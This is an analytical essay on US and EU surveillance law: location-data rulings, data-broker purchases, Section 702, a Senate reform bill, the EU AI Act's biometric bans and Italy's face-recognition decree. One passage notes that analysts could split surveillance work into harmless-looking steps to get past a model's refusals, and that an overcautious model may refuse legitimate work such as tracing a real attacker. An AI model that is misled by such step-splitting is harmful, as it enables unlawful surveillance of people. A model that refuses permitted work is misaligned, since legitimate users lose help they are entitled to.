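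In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's location records. The records located Timothy Carpenter's phone an average of 101 times a day, to within one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, but left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant. It reasoned that people do not really choose to share their movements with a phone company, because they can hardly live without a phone.

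The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor it was on. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 phones. After police narrowed the list, Google gave them two hours of movements for nine of the phones, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

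The government argued that examining two hours of a person's movements reveals too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan answered that even a few trips can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that police could use a short time window to see who attended a political rally. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching the service on. The Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a search, and left it to a lower court to decide whether their unusual warrant was valid.

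Google had already made such searches much harder. Police sent it 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer the warrants. A developer's design change therefore stopped a form of surveillance before the Court ruled on it, although no law required Google to make the change or keep it.

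### The data-broker gap

Many phone apps record a phone's location and pass it to advertisers or data brokers. The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another is easy to connect with a person. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article from before Chatrie, mentions a supplier whose parent company claims to have location data on over 150 million devices.

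The Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the tax authority have bought location data, according to Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*. *End-Running Warrants* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has also done so, and finds that such purchases broke no existing statute.

This gap comes partly from a 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act. It generally bars phone and email companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it lets them share many of those records with private companies, which can then sell them to the government. The Act also does not cover most weather apps, games or shops.

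Most agencies believe the Constitution allows the purchases too. The Defense Intelligence Agency has said it does not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data. The agency compels nobody to hand over the data, and it buys what an advertiser could buy. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) questions the assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase, and notes that a few government bodies have concluded that it does apply.

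Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* recounts that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, compares the practice to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key to someone's home. The comparison fits the payment better than the landlord's role, because American landlords have no right to let police search a tenant's home, whereas app users have usually tapped a button agreeing that the company may share their data. Since *Chatrie*, however, that agreement has less legal weight.

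Lawyers on both sides can quote Kagan's opinion. She wrote in one passage that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", which suggests that buying it is different. But her conclusion says they intrude when they "access" it, which would include a purchase. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that the important distinction will be whether a person meant to share data with a company or merely left it in the company's care. On that reading, buying phone location data without a warrant is probably unconstitutional, because hardly anyone means to share their location with a data broker.

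No appeals court appears to have ruled on the question. People rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, so few cases are likely to reach a judge. Chatrie also concerned only location data, so agencies would still have a good argument for buying shopping records, which look much more like the bank records in Miller.

### Searches of Section 702 data

Agencies also hold many Americans' messages that they collected while monitoring foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets them require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of non-Americans believed to be abroad. A special court approves the general rules once a year, in documents called certifications, but no judge approves individual targets. In 2024 there were almost 292,000 targets.

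An American who writes to one of these people also ends up in the database, and the FBI can search part of it for the American's name without a warrant. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 supports this argument, showing that FBI staff had improperly searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020.

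The FBI tightened its rules, and Congress added more rules in 2024. Reported FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. These figures depend on what the FBI counts as a search. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a filtering tool that had let staff retrieve Americans' messages without logging a search.

### Four ways to obtain one person's data

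In March 2026, two senators from each party introduced the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which would restrict both government purchases of personal data and Section 702 searches.

Suppose the FBI takes an interest in a nurse in Ohio. She has attended an anti-war protest, and she often emails a cousin in Berlin whom American intelligence agencies are monitoring. The FBI wants to know where she has been for the past two weeks, what she wrote to her cousin and what she buys.

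| How the FBI gets the data | What it needs now | What it would need under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compels a phone or internet company | A warrant for location, but often only a weaker court order for browsing records | A warrant for location, browsing and search records |
| Buys from a data broker | Money | Nothing would suffice in most cases, because the bill forbids the purchase |
| Searches Section 702 data | Internal approval and a reason to expect foreign intelligence | A warrant or FISA order to read the results, with exceptions |
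| Accepts a voluntary handover | No court order if the company is, say, a supermarket | Still no court order |

The FBI already needs a warrant to compel Google or a phone company to produce the nurse's location. Attending a protest is not a crime, so a judge should refuse the warrant if that is all the FBI has. Browsing records are easier to get because the FBI can use a weaker court order, which requires only specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The bill would require a warrant for these records too. It defines search records to include what someone types to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, so the nurse's conversations with ChatGPT would have the same protection as her location.

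If a broker's records were as detailed as Google's, two weeks of them would contain about 10,000 locations for the nurse's phone. The bill would stop federal police from obtaining such data from a company "in exchange for anything of value", including a subscription or licence fee. Police could still buy data that people had voluntarily made public if the seller swore to that under penalty of perjury, but this exception excludes location and biometric data. The ban might therefore end Clearview's sales to ICE and the FBI, although Clearview could argue that its photographs come from "widely distributed media", which the bill does not count as personal data.

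Federal police could not avoid the ban by asking another force for help, as San Francisco's police did with face searches. They could accept personal data from another government body only with an assurance that it had not obtained the data in a way that federal police were forbidden to use. State and local police could still buy data for their own use, but would have to publish how much they spent and roughly how many people the data covered.

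A separate section would bar intelligence agencies from acquiring datasets that include Americans' data, except when they cannot reasonably separate that data in advance. The exception could be large, since commercial datasets often mix people from many countries. Agencies relying on it would have to make every reasonable effort to delete the Americans' records before using the rest.

The military would be only partly covered. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies fall under this section, but neither ban on acquiring data seems to cover a command that is not a police force or an intelligence agency. Such a command would need a warrant to target an American for foreign intelligence, but perhaps not to buy data for another purpose. The omission could matter because the news site Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought a location-tracking tool.

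The nurse's emails to her cousin may already be in the Section 702 database. Under the bill, an FBI agent could still search for her name but could not read her messages without a warrant or a FISA order. There are exceptions for her consent, an imminent threat to someone's life and defence against cyberattacks. Agents would have to record every search term and the reason for the search. If software ran the search, the record would have to name the official who caused it, making it harder for an agency to blame an AI agent.

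The bill defines a search as the use of one or more terms to retrieve information. The warrant rule applies if a term is associated with an American, or if finding information about an American is a significant purpose of the search. An analyst who asked a language model to summarise the cousin's entire mailbox would probably not need a warrant, even though the summary might describe the nurse's family, health and politics.

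The nurse's supermarket could voluntarily give the FBI her shopping records. The bill would not prevent this, because its ban on purchases applies only if the agency gives something of value in return. The bill would require the Attorney General to write rules on masking and deleting data that communications companies disclose in an emergency or to protect their own property, but no judge would have to approve the disclosures. If the supermarket also handed over location data from its app, the nurse could cite Chatrie, but she would have little to cite for her shopping records.

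A supermarket may have no reason to volunteer such records, but a technology company hoping for government contracts might. The gap is smaller for intelligence agencies because their ban covers acquiring data by any means, not only buying it. Lawmakers could extend the same rule to federal police, but they would need exceptions for ordinary cooperation, such as a shop telling the police what a thief took.

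### The agencies' case against a warrant rule

Intelligence officials say a warrant rule for Section 702 would stop searches that protect Americans. When foreign hackers attack a hospital, the FBI may search for the hospital's name to learn what the hackers have stolen. The hospital has done nothing wrong, so agents may be unable to show that it is working for a foreign power or that its messages contain evidence of a crime. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said a warrant requirement would amount to a "de facto ban", because applications would either fail or take too long.

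Officials also argue that the government collected the messages lawfully, and that looking through its own files is not a new search. A federal judge in Brooklyn disagreed in a ruling published in January 2025. She held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for a man's messages in Section 702 data without a warrant, though her ruling does not bind other courts.

The bill's exceptions address part of the agencies' case. In the hospital example, agents could ask the hospital for consent or rely on the exception for cyber defence. These exceptions would help less when agents are trying to find out whether someone is a victim or an accomplice, and asking for consent could alert an accomplice. At the 2024 rate of about 5,500 searches a year, the FBI would need about 15 warrants a day if every search returned messages it wanted to read. Most searches presumably return nothing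 of interest, but the special court handles only a few hundred individual orders a year, so even a fraction of those warrants would add a lot of work.

Defenders of government purchases of commercial data ask why the FBI should not buy what advertisers and foreign spies can buy. One answer is that the FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. The comparison with foreign spies is harder to dismiss, but it is an argument for restricting what data brokers may sell to anyone, which the bill does not attempt.

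### Where the law stands in December 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to require at least a probable-cause warrant for FBI access, so they blocked a long renewal and settled for a ten-day extension (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). After another extension, the section lapsed on June 12.

Surveillance under Section 702 continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved new certifications in March. These are valid for a year, so companies must keep handing over data until March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Reformers had hoped that an expiry date would force Congress to accept new limits, but the certifications relieved most of that pressure by giving the agencies nine more months.

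In November the heads of the CIA and the Justice Department joined the Director of National Intelligence in asking Congress to restore the section. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, before a new Democratic majority takes over, since that majority would probably reform it. The supporters include some Democrats, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include the section in the defence bill.

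The Government Surveillance Reform Act would extend Section 702 until April 2030, so its sponsors are not trying to end the programme. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day they introduced it, and the U.S. Senate record shows no action since. Unless Congress passes the bill by early January, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who should set the limits

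The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the ACLU and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, want Congress to decide. A statute would bind the Pentagon whether it used Claude, ChatGPT or a model of its own. Lawmakers would have to debate it in public, and courts could enforce it. This is the best arrangement if Congress acts, but Congress has a poor record of doing so. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. The same month, an amendment requiring warrants for Section 702 searches failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

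Supporting action by Congress is compatible with supporting limits set by companies. In a brief supporting Anthropic, ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. They also stressed that Anthropic's advocacy for limits on domestic surveillance is important. A company that says publicly what its customer wants to do can inform Congress even if its contract terms don't last.

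Blanche argues that the executive should decide, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and because a commander should not have to check several suppliers' terms during an operation. The executive has also adopted some limits of its own, such as the extra safeguards for sensitive commercial data that the intelligence agencies agreed on in 2024. But a president can change such rules without asking Congress, so they are weakest when the president wants the surveillance. People whose data an agency misuses also generally can't sue under them.

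Developers can limit how their models are used through contracts, as Anthropic did. A contract can forbid uses that the law allows, and it can bind the government years before Congress agrees on a statute. Amodei presented Anthropic's terms partly as a response to the law's failure to keep up with AI. The main weakness of contracts is that customers can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did within a day. A developer may also be unable to see what officials do with its model on a classified network, and it can drop its own terms when it needs the money.

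Training a model to refuse requests doesn't require monitoring the customer, because the refusal happens wherever the model runs. But the model often lacks the necessary facts, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about phishing emails. If an analyst gives it 10,000 location histories without names, the model can't determine whether they belong to Americans or whether a judge approved the search. The analyst could also divide the work into steps that each look harmless. A model that is too cautious, meanwhile, may refuse to help trace a real attacker. Anthropic built versions of Claude for government that refuse less often when working with classified material.

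The September ruling makes both approaches riskier for developers. If a company's influence over its model counts as a security risk, building refusals into the model gives the Pentagon a reason to exclude the company. The full appeals court could still disagree. Unless it does, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose its military business, and its limits will hold only if the government needs the model enough to accept them.

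### Limiting government power without restricting AI

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, claims that limiting the government's power to surveil people does not require restricting AI progress. The Government Surveillance Reform Act is good evidence for this. It would protect most of the nurse's data by restricting what the FBI may obtain and read, without requiring a licence to train a model or limiting any research. The same rules would apply whether an FBI agent used AI or a spreadsheet.

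A restriction on AI development would protect people less than a law on AI use. If Congress capped the size of new models, brokers would still sell people's location data, and existing models could analyse it.

The claim is weaker as a forecast, because Congress may not limit surveillance even if it could do so without slowing AI. The House passed its ban on purchases more than two years ago, and the law has not changed since then, while AI has improved greatly. Someone who expects this to continue might want to slow AI down until Congress changes the law. But that would also delay uses of AI unrelated to surveillance, and nothing suggests that Congress would find a slowdown easier to pass than a warrant rule.

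Enforcement is the harder problem for the foundation's position. The nurse would probably never learn that the FBI had bought her data or searched for her name. The bill relies on search records, inspectors and reports to Congress to reveal violations, and it would bar unlawfully obtained data from court. If she were never charged, she would depend on someone inside the government to notice the violation and be willing to report it.

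## The EU AI Act: banned surveillance practices and exempt research

The American laws and bills described so far control how officials use surveillance systems or which ones they may pay for. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also forbids companies to sell certain surveillance systems, but it exempts research on them. A developer may build a banned system in a laboratory as long as nobody puts it on the market or into service in the EU. The Act therefore comes close to the proposal to regulate use and not development, and many disputes about it concern when development ends.

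### How the Act sorts surveillance systems

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their purpose. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. Annex III contains a longer list of "high-risk" purposes, which are legal if the companies and authorities involved meet certain duties, such as testing the system's accuracy, keeping logs and having a person oversee it. This list includes most face recognition that identifies people at a distance and many tools for police and border guards. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, most systems that fall under an exception to a ban count as high-risk.

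Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as government agencies. The Act would not apply if an intelligence service used an AI system to scan a railway station for a suspected terrorist. If the police then used the same system to look for pickpockets, they would have to follow the Act, because the purpose would no longer be exclusively national security.

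Governments largely decide for themselves what counts as national security, and outsiders can rarely check their claims. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned phone and internet data, and the AI Act's national security exclusion is more explicit than the law the court was interpreting.

The rules on police also do not fully bind every member state. They rest on the EU's powers over data protection, and Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of EU law on policing. Denmark is not bound by the ban on live face recognition, and Ireland is bound only in part.

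### The stages each ban covers

Article 5 refers to three stages. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. "Putting into service" means supplying it to its first user, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. The Act doesn't define "use", but according to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the bans, it covers any later moment in the system's life.

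| Practice | Stages the ban covers | Examples of what stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces indiscriminately for a recognition database | Market, service, use | Collecting pictures of one particular person |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Market, service, use | Medical and safety systems, and emotion recognition by police or border guards |
| Inferring political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from someone's body | Market, service, use | Labelling or filtering images that someone obtained lawfully |
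| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile | Market, service, use | Forecasts about places, and tools that support a human assessment based on facts |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | Market, service, use | Scoring that is relevant and proportionate |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Use only | Developing, selling and installing the system |

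In *Article 5*, the ban on inferring sensitive traits begins with "the placing on the market", while the ban on live recognition begins with "the use". A company can therefore advertise and sell live face recognition to a police force. The force breaks the law only when it starts scanning without a valid exception.

Exempting research makes sense if police are ever to use the exceptions to the bans, because someone has to build the system that looks for a kidnapped child. But the cameras and software may already be in place when a government wants to use them more widely.

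The ban on emotion recognition covers sale as well as use. A vendor can't sell a call centre a program that infers from employees' voices whether they are angry. But the ban on putting such systems into service is limited to those supplied "for this specific purpose", so the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that can describe a tone of voice is probably not in breach. A call centre would be in breach if it used the chatbot to infer its employees' emotions from their voices.

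The Act's preamble raises serious concerns about emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures. That objection applies equally to an asylum seeker at a border and an employee in a call centre, but the ban protects only the employee.

The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the ban on face scraping applies even if the scraper respects websites' opt-outs, and that posting a selfie doesn't count as consent to join a recognition database. The ban also covers databases with other purposes if they can be used for face recognition. But the Commission's guidelines exclude collections of faces used only to train or test a model, provided nobody in them is identified. A laboratory could therefore scrape a million faces to train a recognition model without breaking this ban, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

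It is doubtful that the ban applies to Clearview, whose main customers are American agencies. The Act covers a foreign company if it puts a system on the EU market or if people use the system's output in the EU. The GDPR's rule on monitoring may cover more of Clearview's work. The AI Act is more likely to apply to PimEyes, because Europeans can use its searches.

### A checklist for live face recognition

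The ban on live face recognition applies only if four conditions hold at once, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains:

1. The system identifies people remotely. It compares the faces of people who take no active part with those in a database. A phone that unlocks for its owner only verifies one person, so it doesn't count.
2. It works in real time, meaning without significant delay. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short pause.
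3. The place is accessible to the public. Shops and stadiums count, even if visitors need a ticket. Prisons and border control areas do not.
4. The purpose is law enforcement, by the police or by someone acting on their behalf.

A shop that scans customers for known shoplifters for its own purposes does not meet the fourth condition, so it falls under the high-risk rules and the GDPR instead of the ban. The same condition would decide a case like Project NOLA, the private camera network in New Orleans. If the police had asked for its alerts, the network would probably be acting on their behalf. If it had compiled a watch list on its own initiative, the ban might not apply, even though officers would receive the same alerts.

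When all four conditions hold, police may scan only for one of these purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in a serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

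The Act lists the serious crimes in Annex II. They include murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, but not ordinary theft or taking part in a banned march.

Each of the three exceptions applies only in countries that have passed a law adopting it, and a country may adopt fewer than three. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission for each use from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority. The permission must limit the time, place and people concerned.

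Suppose a child disappears at a Christmas market, and police want to scan everyone who enters the nearest railway station over the next three hours. All four conditions of the ban hold, so the police may search for the child only if national law has adopted the exception for missing people. Even then, they may not add 500 wanted thieves to the watch list. If they cannot get permission in time, they may start at once and request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

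The system still scans every traveller and can produce false matches. The Act therefore forbids police from making a decision that harms someone, such as to arrest them, based solely on a match.

### Searching the recordings later

If the police record the station and search the video that evening, the ban does not apply. The Act classifies the search as high-risk, and Article 26(10) sets looser conditions for finding a suspect or a convicted person.

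| | Live scan | Search of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Legal, with conditions |
| Crimes covered | Serious crimes on a fixed list | Any crime |
| Permission | Before use, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a potential suspect |
| National law | Required | Optional, to set stricter rules |
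| Rules apply from | February 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027 |

The exception for a first identification could cover a large share of searches, including those where a detective has a picture of a stranger breaking a window and wants a name. The Act requires only that such a search rest on objective facts linked to the crime. It also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, which should rule out naming everyone at a peaceful march.

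Police who film a crowd at three o'clock and search the footage at six can learn the same names as they would with live recognition, so the delay makes little difference to the people filmed. When French police searched stored video after the riots of October 2026, the ban on live recognition did not apply, and the conditions for later searches had not yet taken effect.

In March 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attendees risked fines of up to about €500. Attending a banned march is not among the crimes listed in Annex II of the AI Act, so live scanning would have been illegal. Rights groups argued that the Hungarian system was fast enough to count as live. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not pursue those who had taken part, which left it unsettled whether the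 system counted as live.

Other laws can fill part of the gap. In Austria, police compared a photograph taken at a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, and an innocent person became the target of a criminal investigation. The digital rights group epicenter.works filed a complaint, and the country's data protection authority found the search unlawful, according to the group's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. Article 26(10) doesn't apply yet, so the decision probably rested on data protection law.

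### What counts as research

The EU AI Act exempts research in two clauses. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Companies as well as universities can rely on Article 2(8), even if their aim is commercial.

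Suppose a university team builds a program that infers from pupils' faces whether they are bored. The team can train it on recordings of paid volunteers because Article 2(8) exempts this research, although the GDPR still governs the recordings. A company that later sold the program to schools would break the ban on emotion recognition in education.

A trial in a real classroom falls between these two cases. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt it, because it is real-world testing. The team could rely on Article 2(6) by arguing that the system's only purpose is science. That argument is reasonable if only the researchers see the results. But if the teacher receives a weekly list of bored pupils and acts on it, the system also serves to manage the class, so science is no longer its sole purpose.

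The word "sole" also excludes a program that a university develops with police funding and that detectives use in real cases. Scientists cannot exempt an ordinary commercial product by using it in a study. But nobody has to register research or ask an authority to confirm that it qualifies. In 2023 the legal scholar Liane Colonna asked whether the exemption, then still in draft, could encourage companies to present product development as science. A regulator would probably discover this only once the product was in use.

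The exemptions achieve much of what Perault wanted. They would let a laboratory in Paris develop a method for recognising faces from the side, publish it and train a model without a licence under the Act. They also mean the Act does little to slow the technical progress that makes surveillance cheaper.

### Systems that never leave the company

The Act can apply to a system that is never sold, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A supermarket chain that wrote its own program to monitor cashiers' moods would therefore break the ban on emotion recognition at work.

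The dispute is over whether Article 2(8) exempts developers that use an unreleased system internally. On one reading, it does, because everything a company does before release is development. On the other, the company has put the system into service once it relies on it for ordinary business. The second reading fits the definition of putting into service better. It also makes more sense for surveillance, since an employee loses as much privacy to an in-house program as to one the employer bought.

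The boundary between research and use is still hard to find in practice. An AI company might test a monitoring tool on its own engineers for a month, then keep it running unchanged because the security team finds it useful. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern general-purpose models, also involve the question of how far the research exemption extends.

### Publishing code

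Researchers complain that publishing their code could bring them under the Act. Scientists are expected to share code so that others can check their results, but a public release is also a way of supplying a system, and the Act's definition of market supply includes free systems.

The definition also requires a commercial activity, which should protect a doctoral student who posts a face-matching program with no commercial purpose. That protection is less clear if the student's supervisor owns a start-up that sells services based on the program, or if a camera manufacturer paid for the project. The Act separately exempts open-source software, but not prohibited or high-risk systems, which are the categories that matter for surveillance.

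I think the danger to most researchers is small. Several of the bans depend on the purpose for which someone supplies a system, so a clear statement that the code is for research should help. A general exemption for published code would create a worse problem, because a vendor could release a banned system as "research" and charge customers for installing it. Still, a university lawyer advising on a particular release has little guidance, and may tell the team to keep its code private.

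### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendments to the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the law on June 16. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27. It left the existing surveillance bans and both research exemptions unchanged.

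The main change for biometric systems is that the duties for systems on the Annex III list will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

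The delay covers the accuracy and logging requirements for face recognition and the conditions for searching recordings. It also affects live scanning. The Future of Privacy Forum lists a check by two qualified people among the safeguards for a match, but Article 14, which requires that check, is postponed. The fundamental rights assessment probably still applies to live scanning, because Article 5 itself requires it.

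Systems that reach the market before December 2027 get more time to comply. If a police force starts using a face-search system in November 2027, the force and the vendor have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. A shop using that system may never have to comply if the design stays the same. The vendor can keep selling identical copies after the deadline, because the grace period depends on when the first unit reached the market. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch products before December 2027 and to avoid improving them much afterwards.

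The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Developers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. A face recognition company could use such data to check whether its software makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

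Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to create fake intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans the sale of a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The preamble says the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying capabilities. But it lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse among the possible precautions, so a rule on release will also affect how developers train their models.

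None of the surveillance bans contains a duty like the one in the rule on intimate images. Article 5 doesn't require a developer to prevent its chatbot from explaining how to run face recognition on 500 camera feeds. Lawmakers could copy the rule on intimate images to regulate that kind of help without restricting research.

### Italy's law on live face recognition

Italy has used the exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification. On June 24, 2026, the government sent parliament a draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Camera dei Deputati, 2026). *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) reported that the EU warned Italy at the end of July that using AI to monitor citizens would break the Act.

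The cabinet approved a narrower version on August 4, which limited what police could do with data collected in public places and strengthened judicial oversight. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes to the EU's warning but also describes tensions within the governing coalition, so the changes can't be attributed to the warning alone.

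According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), Italian police may use live scanning to prevent a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, or to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping. Italy did not adopt the exception for finding suspects. Software on existing cameras may identify people only after a crime and only if they are already under suspicion.

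Police may compare faces only with a database built for that one operation, and they must delete the database when the permission expires. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said police may not use databases containing large numbers of images from the internet, which would rule out a service like Clearview.

The most serious doubt is about who gives permission. According to Il Post, police apply to a public prosecutor, whereas an independent judge usually decides on other intrusive measures in criminal cases. In an emergency, police can begin after phoning the prosecutor. They then have 24 hours to apply, and the prosecutor has up to another 24 to answer. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), in il Giornale, describes checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, but Sisto did not explain how they would divide the work.

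In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Estonian prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone data. Someone scanned by live face recognition in Italy could make the same argument about a prosecutor who approved the scan. The government could answer that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and that the AI Act lets a judicial authority give permission.

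Italy's facial recognition rules took effect on September 30 as Legislative Decree 160/2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The next day, McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported much activity over live facial recognition elsewhere in Europe too. Because each country chooses its own exceptions, the same scan may soon be legal in one EU country and illegal in another.

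### Who can enforce the bans

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower figure. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that sold banned emotion recognition software could be fined at most €140,000, although regulators could also order it to withdraw the product. The lower cap addresses Perault's concern about burdens on start-ups, but it weakens the ban's effect on small surveillance vendors.

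The Act lets each country decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. People can complain to a regulator, but the Act, unlike Illinois's biometric law, gives them no right to sue for damages.

Courts have begun to consider the rules. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* (Preuss, 2026), by a Czech lawyer, describes a decision on biometric identification that drew on the Act's preamble and weighed how far the use was limited in time and place. Preuss names neither the court nor the case, so the decision is weak evidence of how judges will apply the ban. Italy's decree is better evidence that the Act can influence a government, at least while a law is still in draft.

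### Objections from rights groups and companies

Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors policing and borders, objects to the Act's special treatment of police and border agencies. The Act creates a public register of high-risk systems, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't read. The EU's own large databases on travellers and asylum seekers have until the end of 2030 to comply. A migrant may therefore have less protection than an office worker, and less chance of learning which system was used on them.

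Police can fairly argue that publishing a camera's position or the names on a watch list would help criminals evade their systems, but this is a poor reason to hide the fact that a force owns a face recognition system. The Act already requires some openness about live scanning, since the Commission must publish annual reports with combined figures on its use.

Companies object mainly to uncertainty. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years because the rules were unclear and overlapped. They had a good case about the high-risk duties, since the standards meant to explain them were late, but a weaker one about the bans, which are much shorter and come with detailed guidelines.

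The Omnibus gave companies most of the extra time they had asked for, but the delay also left police searches of recordings without the Act's safeguards for another 16 months. The Omnibus did not help researchers worried about publishing code. The Commission could help them without weakening any ban by giving examples of releases it does and doesn't regard as commercial.

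## Export and manufacturing controls on surveillance technology

The AI Act bans the sale of certain surveillance systems in the EU, but it doesn't stop a European company from selling them to a police force elsewhere. Governments regulate that trade through export controls, which require a licence before anyone sends particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States also bans the manufacture and sale of wiretapping devices, and keeps a list of foreign organisations that can't receive American technology without a licence. All these rules apply before anyone has used the product, so officials have to distinguish harmful sales from legitimate ones without seeing how the buyer uses it.

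### What the Wassenaar states agreed to control

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export should require a licence. It is not a treaty. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides which licences to grant. The lists change only when every member agrees.

After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists and campaigners revealed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments in the region. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of two kinds of product to the dual-use list (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). One was network surveillance systems, which monitor internet traffic in bulk, pick out messages by name or email address and map who knows whom. The control applies only to systems that perform all the functions it specifies. According to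 Lawfare, it covered a narrow set of products and was widely accepted.

The other addition, "intrusion software", caused years of argument. Software meets the definition if it satisfies two conditions:

1. Its makers designed or modified it specially to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections.
2. It extracts or changes data, or it alters the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

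The Wassenaar states controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, a term that in export law includes technical information.

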